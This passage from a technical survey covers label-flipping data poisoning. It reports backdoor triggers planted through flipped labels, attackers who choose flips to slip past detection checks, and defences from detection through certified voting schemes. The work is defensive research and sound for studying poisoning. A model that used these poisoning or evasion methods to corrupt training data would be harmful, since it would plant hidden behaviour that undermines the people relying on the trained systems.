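Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this second idea against FLIP, an attack that changes only training labels but teaches a network to assign the attacker's chosen class to images with a trigger pattern. With 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels flipped, a network classified 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. The flips were strongly correlated in direction, with 1,297 made to trucks and 1,209 changing the label to "deer".

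The defender has no verified labels and deletes suspicious examples before training. Dey and Islam changed one part of the check for suspicious examples at a time. They compared features from three sources: a network trained on the poisoned labels, DINOv2 (a public image model trained without labels), and a network trained on the clean labels. A real defender would not have the clean-label network, but comparing against it shows whether the poisoned labels damage the features.

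They also compared ways to score a label. The neighbour score is the share of an example's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The prototype score measures how much closer the example is to another class's average than to its labelled class's average. These averages leave out the most distant 20% of each class. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.03 for guessing.

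| Score and attack | Poisoned network | DINOv2, smaller version | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Prototypes, truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Neighbours, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Prototypes, dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Both scores do badly on the poisoned network's features because training has moved the flipped examples towards their new class. The clean network has the same design and gives near-perfect results, so the design is not the cause. Good features are necessary, but once the defender has them, the choice of score matters about as much. For the neighbour score, moving to DINOv2 adds 0.30 to 0.35, and switching to prototypes then adds another 0.37 or 0.38. Dey and Islam's conclusion that the feature space matters, not the statistic, is therefore stronger than their figures support.

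They also counted how many clean images each method deletes to catch 90% of the flips. SPECTRE, activation clustering and spectral signatures are earlier defences that look for unusual groups or directions in the poisoned network's features.

| Method | Clean images deleted, truck to deer | Clean images deleted, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
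| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

A defender would have to choose the cut-off without knowing which labels are wrong. With cut-offs chosen this way, the prototype check deleted 2,981 images in the truck attack and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2%, with 92.2% accuracy on ordinary images. SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and left a success rate of 1.0% and accuracy of 90.9%. The dog attack was harder to remove, and the prototype check only reduced its success rate from 94.7% to 24.3%. For comparison, a network trained on clean labels misclassifies 6.1% of dogs with the pattern as cats.

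Dey and Islam retrained the network after each deletion because a method that detects flipped labels well may still leave the model unsafe. On the dog attack, confident learning had an AUC of 0.959 for ranking flipped labels above correct ones, slightly better than the prototype check's 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the prototype check. Part of this discrepancy comes from the choice of detection score, because the AUC covers the whole ranking and a defender deletes only from the top. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top, was higher for the prototype check (0.73) than for confident learning (0.35).

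Jagielski and colleagues found a more extreme case, where detecting the poisoned examples did little to repair the damage. In one attack on a group of faces, activation clustering found every poisoned example, but it removed 25.7% of the data. Retraining reduced the damage to the group only from 22 points to 19, and error outside the group rose by 3.8 points.

The prototype check did much worse against an attacker who knew about it. When the attacker chose flips with low prototype scores, the check found only 1.4% of them in the dog attack, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. Avoiding detection also weakened the attack. Its success rate fell from 94.7% to between 14% and 24% after deletion, and deletion accounted for only 4 or 5 percentage points of that drop. This attacker could not redesign the whole attack around the defence, so a more capable attacker might do better.

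The study covers one dataset and one network design, and DINOv2 already represents such photographs well. Medical scans or factory images might not form such clear groups. The experiments also do not test the local-majority problem, because FLIP changed about a quarter of the truck labels and most trucks kept the right label. If an attacker flipped most labels in one DINOv2 neighbourhood, the neighbour score should fail as it does in any other feature space. The prototype score should work better because it depends on the average of a whole class, unless the flipped examples already resemble their new class.

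### Influence on verified examples

A defender with some verified labels can also check for flipped labels using influence estimates. For each training example, the defender estimates how much the loss on the verified set would fall if that example's label were changed. An older version removes one example at a time and retrains, which Paudice and colleagues say scales poorly.

Correlation between flips should make this check more effective. In the earlier approximation for logistic regression, the estimate for one flip is proportional to the sum of its pair terms with all the flips, including itself. If 20 equally strong flips are aligned, the estimate for each is 20 times what it would be for that flip alone. If the flips are unrelated, the other terms mostly cancel. But the approximation holds only for small changes to the model, and influence estimates are less reliable for deep networks.

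The verified set also has to include examples that the attack harms. In the subpopulation experiments, the most harmed CIFAR-10 groups for VGG-16 each made up about 0.7% of the data. If 100 verified examples are chosen at random, there is about a 50% chance that none comes from such a group, and it takes 427 examples to reduce that chance below 5%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse and carefully annotated validation set, but point out that the defender would need to know which groups an attacker might target.

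### How many labels to verify

There is little direct evidence on how many verified labels a defender needs. Paudice and colleagues used 100 without varying the number, and Dey and Islam used none. A calculation suggests a few hundred can be enough to find concentrated flips if the defender spreads the checks well.

Suppose the defender sorts the training set into 100 clusters and checks three labels in each. If two thirds of a cluster's labels are wrong, the defender has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If 5% of labels are wrong through ordinary mistakes, the defender will also find a wrong label in about 14 clusters the attacker didn't touch, and will have to check more labels in those. The method works only if the clusters roughly match the region the attacker chose. Scattered flips are harder to find this way because no cluster has an unusually high share of wrong labels.

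A defender with older data from a trusted source can compare its label proportions with those of the training set before checking any individual labels. In the 300-example region, the share of negative labels would jump from zero to two thirds, far more than chance would explain. Without the older data, a cluster in which nearly every label is wrong looks the same as a clean cluster of the other class.

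A defender who records who supplied each label can compare annotators in a similar way. Suppose an honest annotator marks 5% of spam as "not spam". On 20 messages the defender knows are spam, this annotator has about a 0.03% chance of making six or more such mistakes. An annotator who reverses half of the spam labels has a 98% chance. An attacker can avoid this test by spreading the flips over many accounts, each with only a few labels, so the defender would also have to look for groups of accounts that make the same mistakes.

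## Training methods that reduce the effect of flips

Relabelling and deletion work only if the defender can tell wrong labels from right ones, which correlated flips make difficult. A defender can instead keep every label and train the classifier so that wrong labels affect it less. Most such methods limit the effect of each label separately, so they work better against scattered flips than coordinated ones.

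### Spreading weight over more training points

An ordinary SVM may depend on only a few of its training points. Suppose that 40 of 200 points have the full weight C, the rest have none, and 20 of those 40 have flipped labels. These 20 points make up 10% of the training set but have half of the total weight. If all 200 points had equal weight, they would have 10% of it.

The robust SVM in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* applies a correction that spreads the weight. It uses another way of writing SVM training, in which the learner chooses weights αᵢ between 0 and C, with equal totals for the two classes, to minimize

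½ Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ αᵢ

The double sum depends on the labels only through the products yᵢyⱼ. Suppose every label flips independently with probability η. The product for two different examples changes sign only if exactly one of them flips, which has probability 2η(1 − η). Its average is therefore

(1 − 4η(1 − η)) yᵢ yⱼ

When i and j are the same example, the product is always 1. The corrected SVM trains with these averages in place of the original products. If η is 10%, every term for two different examples shrinks to 64% of its size, while each example's term with itself stays the same.

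With an RBF kernel, this is equivalent to shrinking the whole double sum to 64% and adding a penalty of 0.18 αᵢ² for each example. Because the weights are squared, the total penalty is smaller when weight is spread over more points. A weight of 1 on a single point adds 0.18, but splitting it equally between two points adds 0.09 in total.

The formula does not fit correlated flips. If two labels always flip together, their product never changes, so its average should not shrink. The correction still spreads the weight when an attacker flips a whole region, but it does not depend on which labels flipped together. The defender also has to guess η.

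*Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) tested the correction on 60 artificial training points, 18 of which had their labels flipped by the ALFA-tilt attack. The test error was 60% for an ordinary SVM and 48% for the corrected one. Without flips, the errors were 3% and 5%, a difference of one test example out of 40.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach gave the corrected SVM the true flip rate and found little benefit (*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, 2025). On Moon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the corrected SVM was 93.0% accurate after ALFA-tilt flipped 10% of the labels, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary SVM. At 25%, both were about 72% accurate. On the digits 1 and 7, the corrected SVM was slightly worse than the ordinary one at every flip rate. The correction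 also lowered accuracy on clean data, from 96.8% to 94.0% on Moon and from 99.2% to 98.7% on the digits. These tests used the same flipped labels for every defence, so the attacker did not adapt to the correction.

Even perfectly equal weights do not stop correlated flips, as the averaging classifier in the 200-point example showed.

### Penalizing only the largest weight

The infinity-norm SVM of Demontis and colleagues spreads the weight in another way. Its classifier is f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, and training minimizes

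max |αᵢ| + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The penalty depends only on the largest weight. If that weight is 0.3, every other weight can also rise to 0.3 without increasing the penalty, so the classifier tends to use many training points. The weights can also be positive or negative. In an ordinary SVM, a training point always pushes predictions toward the label it was given, but here a flipped point can push them toward its true class if this reduces the loss on other points.

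Demontis and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that links how a classifier penalizes its weights to the changes in training data it can tolerate. The theorem covers bounded changes to features, but a flip changes no features. They extend it to flips by analogy, since an attacker with a small budget also changes only a few training points. The method therefore has no proven limit on the damage from flips.

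In the 60-point example, the infinity-norm SVM had an error of 15% after the attack. The error was 38% for a least-squares SVM, which penalizes squared errors and gives every point some weight. Both used C = 0.01, while the ordinary and corrected SVMs used C = 1. C does not mean quite the same thing in each method, but some of the improvement may come from stronger regularization, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights.

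The larger test used about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files. Its 736 features counted each file's calls to particular JavaScript functions. Demontis and colleagues trained on 60% of the files and flipped up to half of the labels, either at random or with ALFA-tilt. They report that the infinity-norm SVM was the most accurate of the four under ALFA-tilt and also did well under random flips, but they show the results only as curves. Six smaller datasets gave similar results, and the least-squares SVM also did well on them.

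The attacker in these tests knew the trained classifier's weights, but Demontis and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new flips against each defence. This matters because ALFA-tilt tends to select points with zero weight, and an infinity-norm SVM may have very few of these. A search designed for that SVM would need to score points differently. Spreading the weight also slows predictions, because if every training point has some weight, checking one new PDF file means comparing it with about 10,000 others.

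A defender can get part of the same effect from an ordinary SVM by lowering C, which evens out the weights. But too much regularization can reduce accuracy both with and without flips. Bal and colleagues tested a linear least-squares classifier on the digits 1 and 7 with a penalty of either 0.01 or 12,291. The heavier penalty lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 94.0% with clean labels and from 70.6% to 54.8% with 25% of the labels flipped. This classifier also trained on deliberately randomized labels, so the result may not carry over to other models.

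### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the defender knows how often each class receives each wrong label, training can take this into account. A noise matrix lists these rates. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to use one. In forward correction, the network predicts the true class, and the matrix converts this into a prediction about the training label. With two classes, let p be the network's probability that the true class is +1. The predicted share of +1 labels is then

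(1 − η₊) p + η₋ (1 − p)

where η₊ is the flip rate for positive examples and η₋ the rate for negative ones. Training compares this share with the labels in the data.

Backward correction changes the loss itself, using the inverse of the matrix. If both flip rates are 20%, the corrected loss is

(0.8 × loss on the given label − 0.2 × loss on the other label) / 0.6

Suppose an example has a loss of 0.1 on its true label and 2.4 on the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.67 if the label is right and 3.17 if it has flipped. With an 80% chance that the label is right and a 20% chance that it has flipped, the average is 0.1, the loss on the true label. Forward correction often performs better in practice. One possible reason, given in the 2016 paper, is that backward correction can multiply some losses by far larger numbers than others, which makes training harder.

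Both corrections assume that all examples of a class have the same flip rate. Suppose the attacker flips 100 labels in each class of the earlier set of 1,000 examples, which has 500 per class, and the network's output can match the mix of labels around each point. If the flips are scattered, 80% of the labels around a typical positive example are still +1. The predicted share of +1 labels is 0.6p + 0.2, which matches the data when p is 1, the correct value for a positive example.

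Now suppose the 100 flips among the positive examples all fall in a region of 150 positive examples. Only a third of the labels there are +1, and solving 0.6p + 0.2 = 1/3 gives p = 0.22. Without the correction, the network would output 0.33, so the correction has made it more confident in the wrong class.

The correction helps more when all the flips go in one direction. If the attacker flips 200 positive examples and no negative ones, the predicted share is 0.6p, so the network predicts +1 wherever at least 30% of the labels are +1, compared with 50% without the correction. It would then classify a region of 300 examples with 200 flips correctly. An attacker who knows about the correction can still flip more than 70% of the labels in a smaller region, but the largest region they could take over with 200 flips would shrink from 399 examples to 285.

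The defender usually has to estimate the matrix. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), backward correction starts from the outputs of a network trained without correction. A simple version uses the examples that this network assigns to each class most confidently. If the flips are concentrated in one region, those examples may all lie outside it. The estimated flip rate would then be close to zero, and the correction would change almost nothing.

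Estimates can be poor even without an attacker. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* found that estimating the matrix removed most of the benefit at a high noise rate. The paper leaves open the question of flip rates that depend on the individual example. The survey mentions a later method that estimates such rates, but it is meant for noisy data. A test against an attacker would have to let the attacker adapt the flips to the estimate.

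### Training against simulated flips

FLORAL, the defence that Bal and colleagues propose, flips labels during training to make the classifier less sensitive to them. They describe it as a game with a leader and a follower. The learner moves first by choosing the SVM's weights, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping labels. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker lists the B training points with the largest weights, picks k of them at random and flips their labels. In the experiments, B is twice k.
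2. The learner adjusts every weight slightly to suit these labels.
3. The learner brings all weights back between 0 and C and restores equal totals for the two classes.

Each round starts from the original training labels, so the flips do not accumulate. Training the SVM takes 500 rounds on Moon and 1,000 on IMDB film reviews.

In step 2, the learner changes the weight of example i by

−s (yᵢ Σ αⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) − 1)

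where s is the step size and the labels are those after the simulated flips. Apart from the constant b, the first part inside the brackets is the product yᵢ f(xᵢ). The weight rises when this product is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. Because the flips keep changing, the learner cannot rely for long on any one high-weight label.

The same procedure can undo some real flips. A mislabelled point often becomes an error point with weight C, which puts it near the top of the attacker's list of points to flip. Flipping it then restores its true label. On the Moon dataset, FLORAL corrected 25–35% of the labels that were initially wrong.

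FLORAL's simulated attacker chooses points by weight and does not check whether their flips reinforce one another, so FLORAL trains against influential flips but not specifically against correlated ones.

### Does the training converge?

Bal and colleagues prove that the weights settle at an equilibrium if training starts close enough to it and the steps are small. At an equilibrium, the learner has no reason to change the weights, given the attacker's response. The theorem does not establish how accurate the resulting classifier is.

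Several of the proof's assumptions do not match the experiments well. The proof requires a clear gap between the kth largest weight and the next one, but all error points in an SVM have the same weight C, so ties are likely. It also assumes that nearby weights always lead to the same flips, but the actual algorithm picks flips at random from a longer list, so the labels can keep changing even at the equilibrium.

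The proof also relies on each step reducing the largest error in any weight. Bal and colleagues state that a small enough step ensures this, but for an RBF kernel their formula gives a reduction only if each point's similarities to all the other points add up to less than 1. With 500 points crowded into two crescents, the sum would normally be much larger. A proof that measured distance differently might avoid this. Their result on convergence from any starting point needs even stronger conditions.

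### FLORAL against other attacks

The table compares accuracy at the end of training with 25% of the labels flipped. The farthest-first attack measures distance from a linear classifier's boundary. The greedy attack and neighbour relabelling come from Paudice and colleagues.

| Data and attack | Ordinary SVM | Corrected SVM | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, no flips | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
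| Moon, farthest first | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Moon, ALFA | 75.0% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Moon, ALFA-tilt | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| Moon, greedy | 82.2% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| Digits 1 and 7, ALFA-tilt | 71.3% | 70.1% | 52.6% | 78.8% |

FLORAL did well against attacks that differ from the one it simulates, including the coordinated flips of ALFA-tilt, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean data. Its advantage was less consistent at lower flip rates. When ALFA flipped 10% of the Moon labels, neighbour relabelling reached 95.4% accuracy and FLORAL reached 90.2%. When the greedy attack flipped 5%, the ordinary SVM did slightly better than FLORAL.

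Bal and colleagues also report the highest test accuracy that each method reached during training. For FLORAL, this is sometimes much higher than the final accuracy. With 10% of the Moon labels flipped by ALFA-tilt, for example, it peaked at 97.1% and ended at 92.8%. A defender would need correct labels to know when to stop training. For the main Moon results, they also tried several values of k and reported the best one. More simulated flips lowered accuracy on clean data but helped when many labels were already wrong, so a defender who does not know the flip rate may choose a poor value of k.

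The IMDB experiment used 20,000 reviews for training. Bal and colleagues used the gradients of RoBERTa, a language model, to identify influential reviews and flipped those reviews' labels. They then compared RoBERTa with SVMs trained on the 768 features from its last layer.

| Flip rate | RoBERTa | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
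| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

At a flip rate of 40%, FLORAL was about 9 percentage points more accurate than RoBERTa, but the ordinary SVM was nearly as accurate as FLORAL. It is unclear whether the network that supplied the features was trained on clean or flipped labels. If it was trained on clean ones, the SVMs benefited from correct labels that the attacked RoBERTa was not trained on. The ordinary SVM lost only about 5 points of accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong, so these flips may not have reinforced one another much. A comparison with random flips would help show whether they did.

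Bal and colleagues generated the flips in these tests with other models or fixed rules, not by searching for flips that damage FLORAL itself. They acknowledge that the defence may work less well against other attacks. A stronger test would train FLORAL in full on each candidate set of flips and keep the set that did the most damage.

Bal and colleagues also tested a neural network trained to withstand small changes to its input features. This training gave almost no protection against flipped labels. With 25% of the Moon labels flipped farthest first, the network was 65.5% accurate, compared with 64.7% for the same network without the training.

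### Choosing a different learner

Some classifiers resist wrong labels without any added defence. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained the models on 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and tested them on 2,000. The table shows the effect of flipping 20% of the labels.

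| Classifier | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, points lost | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 7.1 | 83.0% | 5.0 |
| Linear SVM | 84.0% | 5.0 | 76.7% | 6.0 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 94.8% | 0.8 | 84.6% | 0.2 |

Khan and Abusager chose the images uniformly at random and gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, using a single random seed. The forest's losses are about the size of the sampling error for 2,000 test images. The linear SVM's clean accuracy on MNIST is low for this kind of classifier, which suggests it was overfitting. Better-regularized linear models might have lost less accuracy to the flips.

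Much of a random forest's resistance to flipped labels comes from bagging, which trains each tree on a different random sample of the data. The usual method draws as many examples as the training set contains, with repeats, so each tree misses about 37% of the originals. Scattered wrong labels then mislead different trees in different places, and the other trees can outvote the misled ones.

Bagging should help much less against concentrated flips. Suppose 200 of the 300 labels in a region are wrong. If we draw 300 examples from that region at random, with replacement, between 61% and 72% of their labels will be wrong about 95% of the time. Nearly every tree would learn from a wrong majority there, so voting would not correct the error. Khan and Abusager did not test correlated flips or an attacker who knew the learner, and they caution that their results do not show that random forests are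 robust in general.

Demontis and colleagues describe micro-bagging, which trains one SVM on each pair of examples from opposite classes and combines the results. With 100 examples in each class, there are 10,000 pairs, and each example appears in only 1% of them. But if the attacker flips 10 labels in each class, 19% of the pairs contain at least one wrong label. If those flips all push the boundary in the same direction, averaging will not cancel their effect.

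In ordinary bagging, one flipped example can enter the samples of many models. If each model trains on a separate part of the data, one flip can change at most one vote, which makes it possible to prove limits on the damage.

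## Proving that no small set of flips can change a prediction

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one, because nobody can test every possible set of flips. A certificate solves this problem for attacks up to a certain size. It is a proof that a particular prediction stays the same whichever labels the attacker flips, as long as there are no more than r of them. If f_y is the classifier trained on the labels y, a certificate of size r for the test example x means that

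f_z(x) = f_y(x) for every z that differs from y in at most r places

The proof covers random flips, flips that turn the boundary and flips that fill one region, so the defender does not have to guess how the attacker will coordinate them. It also holds if the training labels are already poisoned. If the attacker has made at most r flips, the clean labels are one of the labelings z that the proof covers, so training on them would have given the same prediction.

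A certified prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that always predicts +1 is certified against any number of flips on every example, yet it is wrong about half the time if the classes are equally common. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test examples whose predictions are both correct and certified against r flips.

### One prediction or a whole test set

Most certificates apply to one prediction at a time. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues argue in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that such guarantees suit decisions about loans or parole, because a limit on the average error doesn't guarantee that any particular applicant's result is safe.

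However, single-prediction certificates can greatly overstate how much an attacker can lower accuracy on a whole test set. Suppose a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, and 100 test examples each have a different nearest neighbour. One flip can change any given prediction, so certified accuracy at r = 1 is zero. But an attacker with one flip can change only one of the 100 predictions, which lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

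The discrepancy arises because certified accuracy lets the attacker choose a new set of flips for every test example, but the victim usually trains only once, so one set of flips has to cause all the errors. A collective certificate accounts for this by bounding the number of test predictions that any single set of r flips can change.

### Adding random flips to the labels

The method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, randomized smoothing, uses independent flips to limit the damage from correlated ones. In principle, the defender makes many copies of the training labels, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a model on every copy and takes a majority vote. Let p be the winning class's share of the vote over all possible copies. The result cannot change as long as

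r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

The random flips partly hide the attacker's flips. If q is 0.4, a label that starts as +1 is +1 in 60% of the copies, and in 40% of them if the attacker flips it first. The copies made from clean labels and from attacked labels therefore overlap heavily. The formula measures the difference between the two collections by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows in proportion to r. A prediction with a larger lead in the vote can withstand a larger divergence.

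The table shows the number of flips that the formula certifies.

| Winning share of the vote | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| 99% | 4 | 19 | 80 |
| 99.99% | 11 | 48 | 194 |

For a given vote share, more noise certifies more flips, but it also makes the models less accurate and usually lowers the share. Certifying many flips requires an almost unanimous vote. Certifying 500 flips at q = 0.4 requires the losing class to have no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶ of the vote, which is too small to establish by training a sample of models.

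Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the sampling by using a linear classifier that minimizes squared error. With the labels written as 0 and 1, it predicts class 1 for a test example when

Σ αᵢ yᵢ ≥ ½

The weights αᵢ depend on the features of the training examples and the test example, but not on the labels. Flipping labels at random therefore turns the left-hand side into a sum of independent random terms, each with two possible values. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often such a sum strays far from its average, gives

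P(Σ αᵢ yᵢ ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × the product of the averages of e^(−t αᵢ yᵢ)

for any positive t. The defender searches for the t that makes the right-hand side smallest and uses the result as an upper limit on the losing class's share. This takes about as much computation as ordinary classification, and the certificate involves no chance of error.

The features must not depend on the poisoned labels, so for the digits 1 and 7, Rosenfeld and colleagues took the features from a network trained on the other eight digits. The next table compares the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. The training set had 13,007 images, and the attacker could choose separate flips for each test image.

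| Flips | Undefended, under attack | Certified, q = 0.3 | Certified, q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 63.8% |

The heavier noise lowers accuracy by more than 20 points when there are few flips and helps only when there are many. Even then, the result is modest, since always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

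Smoothing helped more on a smaller and harder task, telling dogs from fish with 1,800 training images. With at most 23 flips per test image, the attack changed over 99% of the undefended network's predictions. The smoothed classifier, with q = 0.0001, had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 62% at 100 flips and 25% at 300.

The formula is also looser than necessary. At q = 0.4, an exact count of the possible label sets certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share, but it can take much longer to compute.

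### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, present a simpler argument that also works for neural networks. Their method for label flips goes as follows:

1. Sort the training examples by their features, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal them in that order into k parts, so that each part gets every kth example.
3. Train one model on the labels in each part. All the models may use the features of the whole training set.
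4. Let the models vote on each test example, with ties going to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

Flipping a label cannot move an example to another part, because the split depends only on the features. Each flip can therefore change at most one model and one vote. Training also has to be deterministic, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random seeds, because otherwise a model's vote could change even if no labels were flipped.

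Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for the original class and 30 for another. A flip that moves one vote to the other class cuts the lead by two. After 19 flips, the original class still leads by at least 51 to 49. After 20, the vote may be tied, so the prediction is certified against 20 flips if ties favour the original class and 19 if they do not. With more than two classes, the calculation uses the lead over the runner-up.

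If the labels in this example are already poisoned, and 15 flips have each moved a vote, the defender sees 55 votes against 45 and can certify at most 5 flips. The 15 flips did not change the prediction, but the defender cannot prove that without knowing the clean vote. Published certified accuracies are based on training with clean labels, and a defender who trains on poisoned labels may get lower ones.

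Flips concentrated in one part are mostly wasted. If each part contains 50 examples, flipping all 50 labels in one part still changes only one vote. In the 70–30 example, the attacker has to change at least 20 models that originally voted for the winning class, each trained on a different part. The attack that needs the fewest flips changes one label in each of those parts, if there are enough parts where one flip changes the model's vote.

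Flips concentrated in feature space do not necessarily pile up in this way. If the earlier training set of 1,000 examples, with 200 flips in a region of 300 examples, is dealt into 100 parts, each part gets about three examples from the region, about two of them with wrong labels. Most of the models may then learn the wrong label for the region, and the vote fails. This does not contradict the certificate, which can never cover more than 50 flips when there are 100 parts.

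A defender could confine the attacker's flips to fewer parts by putting all the labels from one user account into the same part. An attacker with 19 accounts could then change at most 19 votes, however many labels each account supplied. This follows from the same argument, as long as the attacker cannot change which account supplies which label.

### What voting achieves and what it costs

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for label flips. The median certificate is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

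| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 1,000 lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised the median certificate from 25 flips to 392. A single model trained on all the labels might be more accurate than the 50-part vote, so voting may lower accuracy by more than 1.9 points. The certificates are also small relative to the training sets, at 1.1% of the labels for MNIST, 0.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for the traffic signs.

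Much of the accuracy comes from features learned without labels. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can insert and delete examples, in which each model sees only its own part of the training data. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 70.2% accurate and the median certificate was nine insertions or deletions. A label flip counts as one of each, so the median certificate covers only four flips.

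The most extreme result is for the digits 1 and 7. Levine and Feizi sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then made each of the 13,007 labels its own part. Each label counts as one vote on which cluster is which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against up to 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The learning-theory floors described earlier do not rule this out, because they apply to data arranged to suit the attacker. Here the two clusters closely match the digits, so the labels are needed only to determine which cluster is which.

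Other researchers have changed how the training data is divided among models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each example to several models in a fixed pattern to enlarge the certificates for single predictions. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also lists ordinary bagging, whose guarantees hold only with a certain probability, and Hash Bagging, which aims for collective robustness.

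Voting over separate parts of the training data may leave little room for improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, assuming that each part uses the learner that needs the least data. The conjecture is unproven, and even a factor of two would matter to a defender.

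### Exact certificates for wide networks

Smoothing and voting certify a lower limit on the number of flips a prediction can withstand, while an exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam and colleagues derived the first exact certificate for neural networks under label flips, using the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how similar two inputs are by how much the same small changes to the network's weights would affect both outputs, averaged over random starting weights. An infinitely wide network trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on the last layer's weights makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel and no constant b.

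For a test example t that the clean SVM assigns to class +1, the attacker wants to make the score

Σ αᵢ zᵢ k(xᵢ, x_t)

as low as possible, where z is the list of labels after the attack. If the lowest score within the budget is still positive, the prediction is certified. To find the lowest score, Sabanayagam and colleagues use the integer program described earlier, in which the conditions for a trained SVM take the place of the training step.

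The program allows only linear terms, so they replace each product αᵢzᵢ with a new variable v and require that

−αᵢ ≤ v ≤ αᵢ

αᵢ − C(1 − zᵢ) ≤ v ≤ C(1 + zᵢ) − αᵢ

The constraints force v = αᵢ when zᵢ is +1 and v = −αᵢ when zᵢ is −1, so the replacement is exact. Similar steps remove the other products.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also derived an exact collective certificate, which assumes the attacker must use the same set of flips against the whole test set, and applied it to graph networks. On a small social network of karate club members, a single flip could reduce the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%, while a version without the nonlinear step was much more robust. On every dataset they tried, most network designs also showed a plateau at medium budgets, where allowing more flips hardly lowered the worst-case accuracy, which earlier attack experiments had not shown.

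A real network matches the SVM only approximately. The limit on the difference between their outputs shrinks roughly as ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer, so increasing the width from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the limit about sixfold. The certificate holds with high probability if the network is wide enough, but the required width can't be calculated from this formula alone.

### Scoring and sorting the flips

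The integer program is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes ScaLabelCert, which avoids it by using the special case described earlier, an SVM whose C is so small that every training example has the same weight. This holds if, for every training example i,

C Σ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1, summed over all training examples j

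No training example can then have a product yᵢ f(xᵢ) above 1, whatever the labels are, so a flip changes no weights.

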